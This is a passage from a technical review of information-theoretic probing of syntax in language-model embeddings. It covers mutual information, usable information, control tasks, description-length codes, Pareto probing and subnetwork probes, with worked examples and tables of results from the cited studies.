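Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, propose that a probe should estimate mutual information. Let T be a linguistic property, such as the type of a dependency, and let R be an embedding. The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to state T, and H(T | R) is the number still needed by someone who knows R. The mutual information is the difference:

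I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

No probe can predict T with an average loss below H(T | R) bits. Subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the probe with the lowest loss gives the tightest bound. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex. On this view, researchers need not worry that a probe might "learn the task", because learning the task from the embeddings is the same as finding the information in them.

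The argument then turns against probing itself. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that applying a function to data can't increase the data's information about anything else. Suppose that every embedding is unique to one sentence and one position in it. BERT then has an inverse, which recovers a sentence S from its embeddings, and applying the inequality twice gives

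I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

The two ends of the chain are equal, so every term between them is equal too. BERT's embeddings therefore hold exactly as much information about T as the plain sentence does. Pimentel and colleagues worked with part-of-speech tags and dependency labels, but the chain holds for any T, including the whole dependency tree.

Any reversible encoding preserves mutual information, so encrypting the embeddings or mapping them into a Poincaré ball would leave it unchanged. Even projecting them onto a single random direction would almost surely preserve it. There are only countably many sentences, and therefore countably many embeddings. Two different embeddings get the same projected value only if the direction is exactly perpendicular to their difference, and a random direction almost surely isn't perpendicular to any of these differences.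 By this measure, almost any one-dimensional subspace contains all the syntactic information in the embeddings, so the strict version of the linear subspace claim is trivially true. This argument requires infinitely precise numbers, since a 32-bit number has only about 4 billion values, but Pimentel and colleagues also set aside limits on precision.

Their experiments show how far practical estimates are from this ideal. They trained deep neural probes on multilingual BERT in 11 languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word form one vector regardless of context. English dependency labels had an entropy of 4.48 bits. BERT left 0.45 bits of uncertainty and fastText left 1.00. The difference of 0.55 bits was the largest gain in any language, but it is only 12% of the entropy. It is also more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

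For part-of-speech tags, BERT appeared to hold less information than fastText in six languages, with a deficit of 0.13 bits in Turkish. The true mutual information cannot be lower for BERT, because each BERT embedding also determines the word form. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the deficits to the probes' inability to learn that relationship well enough from a finite treebank. They call for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" but do not attempt one.

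### Do models keep the whole sentence?

In 2020, Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different sentences have different embeddings. They argued that there are far more possible vectors than sentences, which makes a coincidence unlikely but doesn't rule out that training gives some sentences the same embedding. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved the assumption for decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, which compute each word's vector from that word and the ones before it.

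The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues concerns the vector of a prompt's last token. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between these vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, meaning that it equals a power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct parameters that give the two prompts different vectors, so the function isn't zero everywhere. Random initialisation almost surely picks parameters outside the set where it is zero, and they show that gradient descent almost surely doesn't move the parameters into that set.

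They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Their algorithm reconstructs a prompt from the hidden states at one layer by trying candidate tokens from left to right. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts.

The result doesn't cover BERT, which uses context in both directions. It also doesn't cover every possible input vector. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) describes language models as invertible only when their inputs are restricted to language, not in the strict mathematical sense.

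In a decoder-only model, a vector in the middle of a sentence depends only on the words up to that point. Compare "She knows the answer" with "She knows the answer helped". "Knows" and "answer" are one edge apart in the first sentence and two in the second, where "answer" is the subject of "helped". The model computes the same vectors for these two words in both sentences, so any probe given only those vectors, linear or hyperbolic, must predict the same distance for both and be wrong about at least one.

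Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not why probes fail. Apart from cases like this one, that seems right for decoder-only models. A linear probe's result then shows only whether the information is in a form the probe can use. Studying linearity therefore requires a measure that depends on what the probe can compute from the vector.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define such a measure. Their motivating example is a set of encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the sender's plans but are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. They therefore restrict the reader to a set V of allowed predictors, called a predictive family. For a predictor f, write f[x](y) for the probability it gives to label y after seeing x. The uncertainty that remains for the best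 predictor in V is

H_V(Y | X) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

where "inf" stands for the lowest value that predictors in V can approach. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in uncertainty compared with having no input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains all functions, V-information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian distribution with fixed variance, V-information is the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the target. If V contains affine functions followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, V-information measures how much information about the target is linearly encoded, meaning that a linear readout can extract it.

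Computation can increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, but *Data Checklist* (2024) points out that processing adds no new information and only makes existing information more usable. Processing can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives a highly nonlinear encoding as the standard example of high mutual information with low usable information.

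Hewitt, who co-invented the structural probe, has since adopted this framework. In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that choosing V amounts to a hypothesis about how a model encodes a property. They describe squared Euclidean, hyperbolic and kernel distances as successive hypotheses of this kind. They also reject the conclusion that probing is pointless, because a code that gave each sentence a unique integer would have the same mutual information with syntax as BERT does but would be less useful.

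Their experiments use affine functions with a softmax. To measure what context adds, they train one probe on a word's context-free vector and another on that vector joined to the contextual embedding, then subtract the first probe's score from the second's. For the type of dependency linking a word to its head, ELMo's first contextual layer added 1.00 bits of V-information and the second added 0.87. A linear readout of a single word's embedding therefore recovers substantial information about its grammatical role beyond what the word's form alone provides. This result applies to labels on edges, not to tree distance, for which an affine readout is impossible.

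V-information has a weakness when one probe family contains another, because the larger family can never do worse. The Euclidean probe is the flat limit of the Poincaré probe, so if V includes all Poincaré probes of a given rank with any negative curvature, its remaining uncertainty can't exceed that of the Euclidean family for any embeddings. V-information doesn't penalize flexibility or the amount of training data needed to find the best probe, so it can't show whether a tiny advantage justifies the extra flexibility.

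### What control tasks measure

Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which assign a random label to each word form, were an earlier attempt to account for a probe's flexibility. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones, depends heavily on the probe's settings. For part-of-speech tagging on ELMo, shrinking a one-layer network from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real labels by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, lowered selectivity slightly, to 4.1.

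Pimentel and colleagues object that the ideal solution to the control task is a lookup table, which needs no learned parameters. Selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although knowing a language includes memorising words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that embeddings hold no information about a control task, because each random label is a fixed function of the word form, and embeddings contain plenty of information about word form.

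In Hewitt and Liang's control task for syntax, each word form is randomly assigned one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The task can test a probe that picks each word's head separately, but the resulting links may not form a tree, which a structural probe needs because it fits tree distances.

Researchers still use control tasks on newer models, often adapting them to the experiment. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original method for part-of-speech tags. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It instead assigns random labels by position in the model's chain of reasoning, because its probes might use position as a shortcut.

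### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the embeddings x₁, …, xₙ, but only Alice has the labels y₁, …, yₙ. If they share a probe p, she can send the labels in

−Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

bits. This is the usual classification loss, summed over the data and measured in bits. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the codelength must also include the cost of getting it to him. Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways.

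The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior α, a probability distribution over possible weights. Training produces another distribution β, which describes the weights that fit the labels. The codelength is

KL(β ‖ α) − E_{θ∼β} Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the weights from the prior, and is the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels. A weight that can vary widely without harming the predictions takes few bits, since Bob needs only a rough value. Training minimises the sum of the two terms, and in Voita and Titov's version it also removes neurons that take more bits to send than they save on the labels.

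The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its initial random values and the training procedure. She sends the first block of t₁ labels with a uniform code, which costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. With θᵢ for the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels, the total is

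t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(y_{tᵢ+1}, …, y_{tᵢ₊₁} | x_{tᵢ+1}, …, x_{tᵢ₊₁})

Take 1,000 labels in four classes, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500. The invented losses below belong to two sets of embeddings:

| Block | Embeddings A: bits per label | A: total bits | Embeddings B: bits per label | B: total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 2.0 | 200 | 2.0 | 200 |
| Next 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 1.4 | 140 |
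| Next 300 | 0.5 | 150 | 1.0 | 300 |
| Last 500 | 0.3 | 150 | 0.3 | 150 |
| All 1,000 | | 580 | | 790 |

Both probes reach the same final quality, but the probe on embeddings A does so with fewer examples, which makes its online codelength 210 bits shorter. A uniform code would take 2,000 bits in either case. Voita and Titov calculate the probe's share of the codelength by subtracting the loss of a probe trained on all the data from the online codelength. If that loss were also 0.3 bits per label, or 300 bits in total, the probe's share would be 280 bits for A and 490 for B.

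*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) defines Bayesian mutual information, which depends on how much data a Bayesian agent has seen. Processing can therefore increase this information, and the measure reflects how easy the information is to extract.

### Random tags and untrained networks

Voita and Titov first compared real part-of-speech tags with Hewitt and Liang's random ones, using ELMo and a neural network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The codelengths are in thousands of bits (kbits):

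| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (context-free) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative. This makes sense because the vectors at that layer are context-free. A random tag depends only on the word form, but a real tag can also depend on context, since a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. The code for the random tags was still over 60% longer. After pruning, the probe for random tags kept 214 and 137 inputs to its second and third layers, compared with 33 and 49 for real tags.

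In eight of ten probe settings, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the random tags than for the real ones, but the code for the real tags was shorter in all ten. When Voita and Titov changed the random seed, the ranking of layers by codelength stayed consistent, while accuracy was sometimes higher for layer 1 and sometimes for layer 2.

Part of the length of the code for random tags is guaranteed, because nothing in an embedding predicts a random draw. Any code must therefore convey, on average, the full entropy of one tag for every word form in the data. The short code for real tags is more informative, since it requires regularities that hold across many words.

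A second experiment is closer to syntax. Voita and Titov trained probes to name the type of a dependency when given the two linked words, and compared trained ELMo with a version that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above:

| Embeddings | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 80.9 | 158 | 175 |
| Layer 1, random weights | 90.3 | 103 | 106 |
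| Layer 1, trained | 94.0 | 80 | 74 |

At layer 1, training shortened the variational code from 103 to 80 kbits. The trained layer 1 code is 78 kbits shorter than the layer 0 code, but a network with random weights achieves 55 kbits of that reduction, or about 70%. Voita and Titov say that a random network gains at most half as much from context as a trained one, but they compare compression ratios, which rise more per bit saved as the code gets shorter.

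Accuracy also differs between the trained and random layers on this task. The trained layer makes 38% fewer errors than the random one, while its variational code is 22% shorter and its online code 30% shorter. Codelength's advantage over accuracy is clearest in the control tasks and in stability.

None of these results directly shows whether syntax is encoded linearly. All the probes are neural networks with hidden layers, so a short code shows that such a network can easily learn to predict the labels from the embeddings, not that the relationship is linear. In the syntactic task, the probe is also given two words already known to be linked and only has to label the link, so it could do this perfectly without being able to find any links itself.

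### A code for whole trees

The online code could, in principle, be used to compare Euclidean, hyperbolic and kernel probes by how many bits each needs to transmit a treebank. The probes would first need to output probabilities, since a code length can't be computed from a predicted distance alone.

The smallest change would be to code each tree distance separately, giving lower probability to values further from the prediction. If the probabilities fall exponentially with the error, the number of bits is close to Hewitt and Manning's absolute-error loss, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. But this code is wasteful, because a 20-word sentence has 190 distances and its 19 edges determine all of them, as Hall Maudslay and colleagues proved. There are 20¹⁸ possible trees over 20 words, so even a uniform code needs only 78 bits. Coding the distances separately would take 95 bits even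 at half a bit each.

It would be better to assign probabilities to whole trees. Each possible edge gets weight 4^(−D), where D is its predicted distance, and the weight of a tree over n words is the product of its n − 1 edge weights. Dividing a tree's weight by the total weight of all possible trees gives its probability. Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem expresses that total as a determinant, so a computer doesn't have to list the trees.

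"The dog she adopted barked" has 125 possible undirected trees, so a uniform code uses 7.0 bits to identify one. In the invented example from the first section, the predicted squared distances of the true edges add up to 4.4. The true tree's weight is 4^(−4.4), or about 0.0022, and the weights of all 125 trees add up to about 0.0238. The true tree therefore has a probability of 9.4% and a code length of 3.4 bits. The minimum spanning tree, which has one wrong edge, has a probability of 12.4%. UUAS counts that edge as a complete miss, but the added code length depends on how much more probable the wrong tree is than the true one.

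The choice of 4 as the base affects the codelength. With the squared RBF distances from the previous section, which put all word pairs in the same order, the true tree takes 5.0 bits to encode because the kernel squeezes the longer distances together. A base larger than 4 would shorten that code. A fair comparison should therefore let each probe learn its own base or, better, its own increasing function from distances to weights. The Euclidean and RBF families can then express exactly the same probabilities, and their codelengths could differ only because one learns faster or needs fewer bits to encode its weights. Hyperbolic probes can put word pairs in a different order from any Euclidean probe with the same projection, so a difference between their codelengths could reflect the geometry.

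An online coding comparison would give all probe families the same rank, blocks of sentences and training budget, then add up each family's bits across the blocks. Unlike V-information, it could favour the Euclidean probe if the hyperbolic probe needed more sentences to learn the same trees. It would need the same untrained-network control as an accuracy comparison.

No published study appears to have made this comparison. Agarwal and colleagues' head-word probe comes close because it produces probabilities, but they judged it by accuracy instead of codelength. *Bird's Eye* (2021) applies information theory to whole linguistic graphs, which are closer to trees than Voita and Titov's labels are.

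A codelength still depends on choices made before any data arrive. Grünwald and Roos (2019) note in their survey, *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, that in the Bayesian version the prior over a model's parameters "has to be supplied by the user". If every embedding is multiplied by 10, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights a tenth as large. Its V-information doesn't change, but the codelength of its weights under a fixed Gaussian prior does. The online code has no explicit prior, but the starting weights and learning rate play a similar role because they determine which probes training reaches quickly.

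Voita and Titov varied the number and width of hidden layers across their ten settings but did not vary the prior, so their stable results don't show how much the prior matters. Hewitt and colleagues add that measuring description length still requires choosing a family of probes. Supporters of Pareto probing also object to the dependence on the prior, and they prefer to report accuracy and complexity separately.

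## Accuracy against complexity: Pareto probing

A codelength adds a probe's complexity to its errors, both measured in bits, so a crude, simple probe and an accurate, complex one can have the same total. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) propose reporting the two quantities separately, and argue that optimising only one leads to nonsensical conclusions. Judging probes by accuracy alone favours the most powerful parser anyone can train, whose score reflects the sentence more than the embeddings. If simplicity is the only criterion, a representation that encodes only word identity often looks better than BERT.

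### From many probes to one area

Pareto probing trains many probes of different complexity on the same embeddings and plots each one's accuracy against its complexity. It then keeps only the Pareto frontier, the probes for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

Pimentel and colleagues compare embeddings by the hypervolume of their frontiers, which for two quantities is an area. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) illustrates hypervolume as the union of boxes, one for each point on the frontier. In Pareto probing, each box stretches from the probe's complexity to an agreed maximum, and from zero to the probe's accuracy.

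Suppose one probe has complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.6, a second has complexity 0.5 and accuracy 0.8, and the maximum complexity is 1. Between 0.2 and 0.5, only the first probe is available, and it contributes 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Beyond 0.5, the second probe contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. The hypervolume is the sum, 0.58. A third probe with complexity 0.7 and accuracy 0.75 would add nothing, because the second probe is simpler and more accurate.

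The hypervolume is also the average accuracy available to someone whose complexity budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Simple probes therefore get most of the weight. A deep network with an accuracy of 0.9 at complexity 0.9 would halve the error rate of the best probe in the example but raise the hypervolume only from 0.58 to 0.59. Because a large benefit from nonlinearity can barely change the hypervolume, the curves matter more for the debate over linear encoding. Pimentel and colleagues advise against publishing hypervolumes without them.

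The normalized area also depends on the maximum complexity. If complexity in the example could go up to 2, the area divided by 2 would be 0.69, even though the probes are the same. Some complexity measures have no natural maximum, so researchers have to choose one.

### Three measures of complexity

Two of the complexity measures in *Pareto Probing*, rank and nuclear norm, apply to linear probes, which multiply an embedding by a matrix W to get a score for each label. The rank of W is the number of independent directions it uses. The nuclear norm is the sum of W's singular values, the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main perpendicular directions. Pimentel and colleagues vary complexity by capping the rank or by adding a multiple of the nuclear norm to the loss.

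The other main measure of complexity works for any probe. Pimentel and colleagues shuffle the labels among the words of the training data, train the same architecture on the shuffled data, and record its accuracy on that data. The better the probe memorises the shuffled labels, the more complex it is. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, by contrast, give all occurrences of a word the same random label and measure accuracy on test data.

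Rank ignores the size of the probe's weights, so it favours embeddings that keep the information in a few directions, even if the signal there is faint, whereas the nuclear norm also depends on the size of the weights and favours embeddings with large values in the useful directions.

When a probe's complexity is measured by how well it memorises shuffled labels, the same architecture can count as more complex on BERT than on fastText. FastText has a single vector for "the", so even a huge network must give every occurrence the same label. BERT computes a new vector for each occurrence, so a large enough network can memorise a separate label for each.

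Pimentel and colleagues also connect the nuclear norm to description length by showing that a squared nuclear-norm penalty corresponds to a prior over matrices, but they mistakenly identify this prior as Gaussian. A Gaussian prior penalises the trace of WᵀW, which is the sum of the squared singular values (the squared Frobenius norm). For singular values of 3 and 4, the trace is 25 but the squared nuclear norm is 49. For singular values of 5 and 0, both are 25. The two matrices are therefore equally simple under the Gaussian prior, while the second, which has a lower rank, is simpler under the nuclear norm.

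### Labelling words and edges

Pimentel and colleagues ran experiments in Basque, English, Finnish, Marathi and Turkish, comparing multilingual BERT with fastText and with two baselines that contain only word identity. One baseline gives each word form a fixed random vector. The other, which they call one-hot, starts with random vectors and trains them along with the probe. For English, they also tested ALBERT and RoBERTa, two relatives of BERT.

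"Pareto Probing" first tests part-of-speech tags and the labels of dependency edges. For each combination of language, embeddings and task, it compares 100 linear probes with 50 networks of up to five hidden layers. The linear probes were almost as accurate as the deep ones, so these properties are close to "linearly encoded" in the sense that a linear probe can read them out. But the tasks are easy. A dictionary that looks up each word's most frequent tag in the training data is right for 86% of English words, and a similar dictionary for edge labels, which looks up the two linked words, is right 68% of the time.

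When complexity was measured by the nuclear norm, one-hot vectors gave the best accuracy among very simple probes in every language. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fastText and one-hot vectors together beat BERT on part-of-speech tags at every level of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues explain that a very simple probe can use little more than a word's identity, which one-hot vectors supply directly.

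The nuclear norm also gives the one-hot vectors an unfair advantage. Training adjusts these vectors, so they are effectively part of the probe, but the norm counts only W. Doubling all the vectors and halving W would leave the predictions unchanged and make the probe look half as complex. The random vectors are fixed, so they cannot be rescaled this way, although they hold the same information. On part-of-speech tags in English, the one-hot vectors have a hypervolume of 0.85 under the nuclear norm, compared with 0.63 for the random ones. Under the shuffled-label measure, which counts the extra capacity to memorise, both score 0.70.

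The choice of measure also affects the comparison between BERT and fastText. These are the hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags, with BERT first:

| Language | Nuclear norm | Rank | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.70 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.50 / 0.57 |
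| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.67 / 0.69 |

BERT is ahead in English and fastText in Turkish on every measure, but the result in the other three languages depends on the measure used. Most of the gaps are so small that we can learn little about the embeddings from them. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that labelling tasks are too easy to reveal what syntactic information contextual embeddings contain, and they turn to full dependency parsing.

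### Parsing whole sentences

Pimentel and colleagues simplified a standard parser by removing the component that reads the whole sentence, so its networks must process each word separately. One small network takes the embedding of a possible head i, and another takes that of a dependent j. The parser multiplies the two outputs together with a weight matrix to get a score. A softmax then turns the scores of all possible heads for j into probabilities.

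With shuffled labels as the measure, accuracy now rises with complexity, and BERT separates from the context-free embeddings in most languages:

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

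In English, ALBERT also scores 0.57 and RoBERTa 0.54.

Marathi is the exception, but this may be because complexity is measured with shuffled labels. The Marathi treebank has fewer than 500 sentences, and a network can memorise shuffled labels more easily when there are few of them. That moves probes towards the complex end of the plot, where they add little area, and it should lower BERT's score most because its vectors never repeat. The part-of-speech results fit this explanation, since BERT beats fastText in Marathi when complexity is measured by rank or the nuclear norm and loses only with shuffled labels.

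The result most relevant to linearity is in the appendix, where Pimentel and colleagues report that linear probes "cannot do as well as MLPs" (networks with hidden layers) on parsing. They don't quantify the gap. Their plots measure complexity by the nuclear norm for linear probes and by memorisation of shuffled labels for MLPs, so only the accuracies are comparable between the two.

The linear probes in this comparison are linear only up to a point. Without hidden layers, the two networks become matrices, and the score of head i for dependent j reduces to

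h_iᵀ M h_j

for a single matrix M. This is a sum of products of coordinates, like the structural probe's squared distance. Unlike squared distance, it can give "dog" as the head of "barked" a different score from "barked" as the head of "dog". The result therefore doesn't compare a nonlinear readout with an affine one. It compares products of linearly projected embeddings with products of nonlinearly transformed ones.

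The deeper networks' advantage is evidence that products of linear projections miss something. The networks process each word separately, so they can't add context as the GRU did in the hyperbolic experiments. But they can still learn from the treebank which kinds of words tend to attach to each other, and some of their advantage may come from these general patterns rather than from the structure BERT has computed for the particular sentence.

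### How many bits nonlinearity adds

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, provide figures that help to judge the size of the gap. They measured how many bits of usable information about the whole dependency tree different probes extract. Their probes multiply edge weights to get the probability of a directed tree, much like the undirected code for whole trees in the previous section. For English, they found:

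| Probe | Score for a link | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | (Kh_i)·(Kh_j) | 23 |
| Attention head | (Kh_i)·(Qh_j) | 28.0 |
| Deep network | nonlinear | 31.2 |

The first two probes both multiply linear projections of the embeddings. They differ only in that the attention-head probe has separate matrices K and Q, so its score need not be symmetric and can depend on which word is the head. About 5 of the 8.2 bits between the weakest and the strongest probe come from dropping symmetry, and only 3.2 come from the deep network. Linear projections thus recover 90% of the information that the deep network found.

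The 3.2-bit gap probably overstates what nonlinearity adds on BERT, because it compares the attention-head probe's result on BERT's layer 7 with the best deep-network estimate from any model. Pimentel and colleagues use that estimate because they assume that all contextual embeddings contain the same total information. The attention-head probe extracted 27.7 bits on ALBERT and 25.5 on RoBERTa, leaving gaps of up to 3.5 and 5.7 bits. The deep networks may not have extracted all the information either, in which case the gap between the attention-head results and what the embeddings contain is larger.

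The symmetric probe is an imperfect proxy for the structural probe, which uses squared distance. Squared distance contains the same inner product but also includes the squared lengths of the two projected vectors, so the structural probe could extract more than 23 bits. The comparison still suggests that undirected probes miss some syntax because they are symmetric, not because it lies beyond a linear projection.

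*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) compares a linear probe with a full parser that has about a thousand times as many trainable parameters. The probe captures many of the dependency edges but makes more errors than the parser on long ones. The paper attributes these errors to the probe's limited expressivity. However, training the parser also fine-tunes the language model, which changes the embeddings. The parser's advantage therefore doesn't show that a more complex probe would recover those edges from the original embeddings.

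### Why equal parameter counts prove little

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge in *Pareto Probing* that the choice of complexity measure affects what researchers conclude about a model. A measure can describe a whole family of probes or one trained probe, and it can capture what a probe could represent or what training tends to find. Capping the rank rules out some matrices, while penalising the nuclear norm allows any matrix but makes training less likely to arrive at one with a large norm.

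The number of parameters is an even poorer guide to flexibility. The function sin(ωx) has one parameter, ω. If the sign of the function decides between two labels, we can produce any labelling of the points 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, however many there are, by choosing ω. Extra parameters can also add no flexibility, as with the 4,096 entries of the Poincaré probe's redundant second matrix.

White and colleagues described their kernel probe as no more complex than the linear one, provided that parameter count is a good proxy for complexity. It isn't a good proxy here, because the RBF and polynomial kernels have the same number of parameters, but only the polynomial kernel can produce a tree that differs from the linear probe's given the same projection.

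In 2022, Pimentel and colleagues avoided choosing a complexity measure by copying the probe's form from the model. In a transformer such as BERT, only attention heads can combine information from several words, so a probe with the form of an attention head shows how much syntax a head could extract. This gives researchers a reason other than simplicity to use linear projections. The model could still use nonlinearly encoded syntax, because a transformer also contains small nonlinear networks that can transform a vector before it reaches a later head. The probe also doesn't show that the heads actually extract the syntax they could, and the attention weights of BERT's own heads did not closely resemble dependency trees.

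### Bayesian evidence and subnetworks

*Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) uses Bayesian evidence to choose between simple and complex probes. The evidence is the probability that a type of probe gives to the correct labels, averaged over a prior on its weights. A probe that is too simple gives the correct labels a low probability whatever its weights, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. The evidence is highest for the simplest probe that explains the data well.

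For part-of-speech tags, other properties of words and the labels of dependency edges, the best probe for real embeddings usually had one or two hidden layers. This is compatible with the finding in *Pareto Probing* that linear probes are almost as good on such tasks. Evidence multiplies over the whole dataset, so it can clearly favour a nonlinear probe even when the nonlinearity hardly improves accuracy. If a network raises the log-probability of each label by only 0.01 on average, 10,000 labels are enough to favour it by a factor of e¹⁰⁰.

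Immer and colleagues also found that linear probes can overfit. Without enough regularisation, a linear probe for German part-of-speech tags did much better on its training data than on test data. The best linear probes for English had many weights close to zero. Restricting a probe to linear functions therefore does not guarantee that it is simple.

"Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias" says that its method, unlike Pareto probing, doesn't depend on a complexity metric, but the method does depend on a prior. Tuning the prior's strength by maximising the evidence removes one arbitrary choice, but researchers still have to choose the form of the prior and which architectures to compare. The paper didn't test whole trees, so its preference for nonlinear probes doesn't directly concern the structural probe.

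Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, search for a parser inside BERT instead of adding hidden layers on top. They switch off some of BERT's weights, leave the others unchanged, and train a final layer to read the parse from the output. Their alternative adds one hidden layer to the intact BERT and uses the same type of final layer. The scores are the percentage of words with the correct head and label:

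| Method | Trained BERT | Random upper layers | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Added hidden layer | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |

The subnetwork gains 10 points on the trained model but does not do notably better on random ones, so it seems to draw on what BERT has learned. Cao and colleagues measure complexity as the number of bits needed to describe the probe's parameters. By this measure, the subnetwork method is more accurate at every level of complexity, and it parses well with only 72 bits, one for each large weight matrix in BERT.

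That figure leaves out the trained final layer, which in both methods contains a matrix for scoring pairs of words. Switching off weights also changes the embeddings, which matters more for the question of linearity. The experiment shows that BERT needs only a few changes to parse well, but not how its unmodified embeddings store a tree.

Causal methods, which alter a model's internal states instead of only reading them, face the same trade-off. They use a map to translate between the model's states and the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. With flexible maps, even language models with random weights matched an algorithm perfectly. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity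 needed for a match was more informative than the match itself. The general proof doesn't apply if the map must be linear, but that restriction doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) finds that some linear maps also connect causally unrelated features, and that more expressive maps make this more likely.

### The missing comparison of tree probes

No published study appears to have compared hyperbolic or kernel probes with the structural probe on a Pareto frontier. The question has attracted little recent work. When Diego-Simón and colleagues reviewed nonlinear probes for syntax in 2025, the latest one they cited was from 2022.

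Chen and colleagues came closest to Pareto probing when they varied the rank of their probes, plotting accuracy against one measure of complexity. The Poincaré probe had its largest advantage at low ranks. But rank counts only the dimensions of the projection and leaves out any complexity added by the hyperbolic readout, which can also use each projected vector's distance from the origin, so the Poincaré probe may not be the better choice for anyone who wants a simple probe.

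Shuffled labels would allow a fairer comparison, but the method would need adapting. Pimentel and colleagues shuffled the heads within each sentence, so the resulting links need not form a tree. Random trees over real sentences would solve this problem, and the study that split the structural probe into a rotation and a scaling has already trained Euclidean probes on them. If the Poincaré probe fitted these trees no better than a Euclidean probe of the same rank but still recovered more real syntax, extra capacity to memorise would not plausibly explain its advantage.

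Both probes would also need the same loss, since Hall Maudslay and colleagues showed that the loss alone can change the scores. With rank as the complexity measure, a gap between the frontiers of the RBF and structural probes would reflect only how each one trains, because both produce the same tree from the same matrix.

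## Tests on controlled sentences

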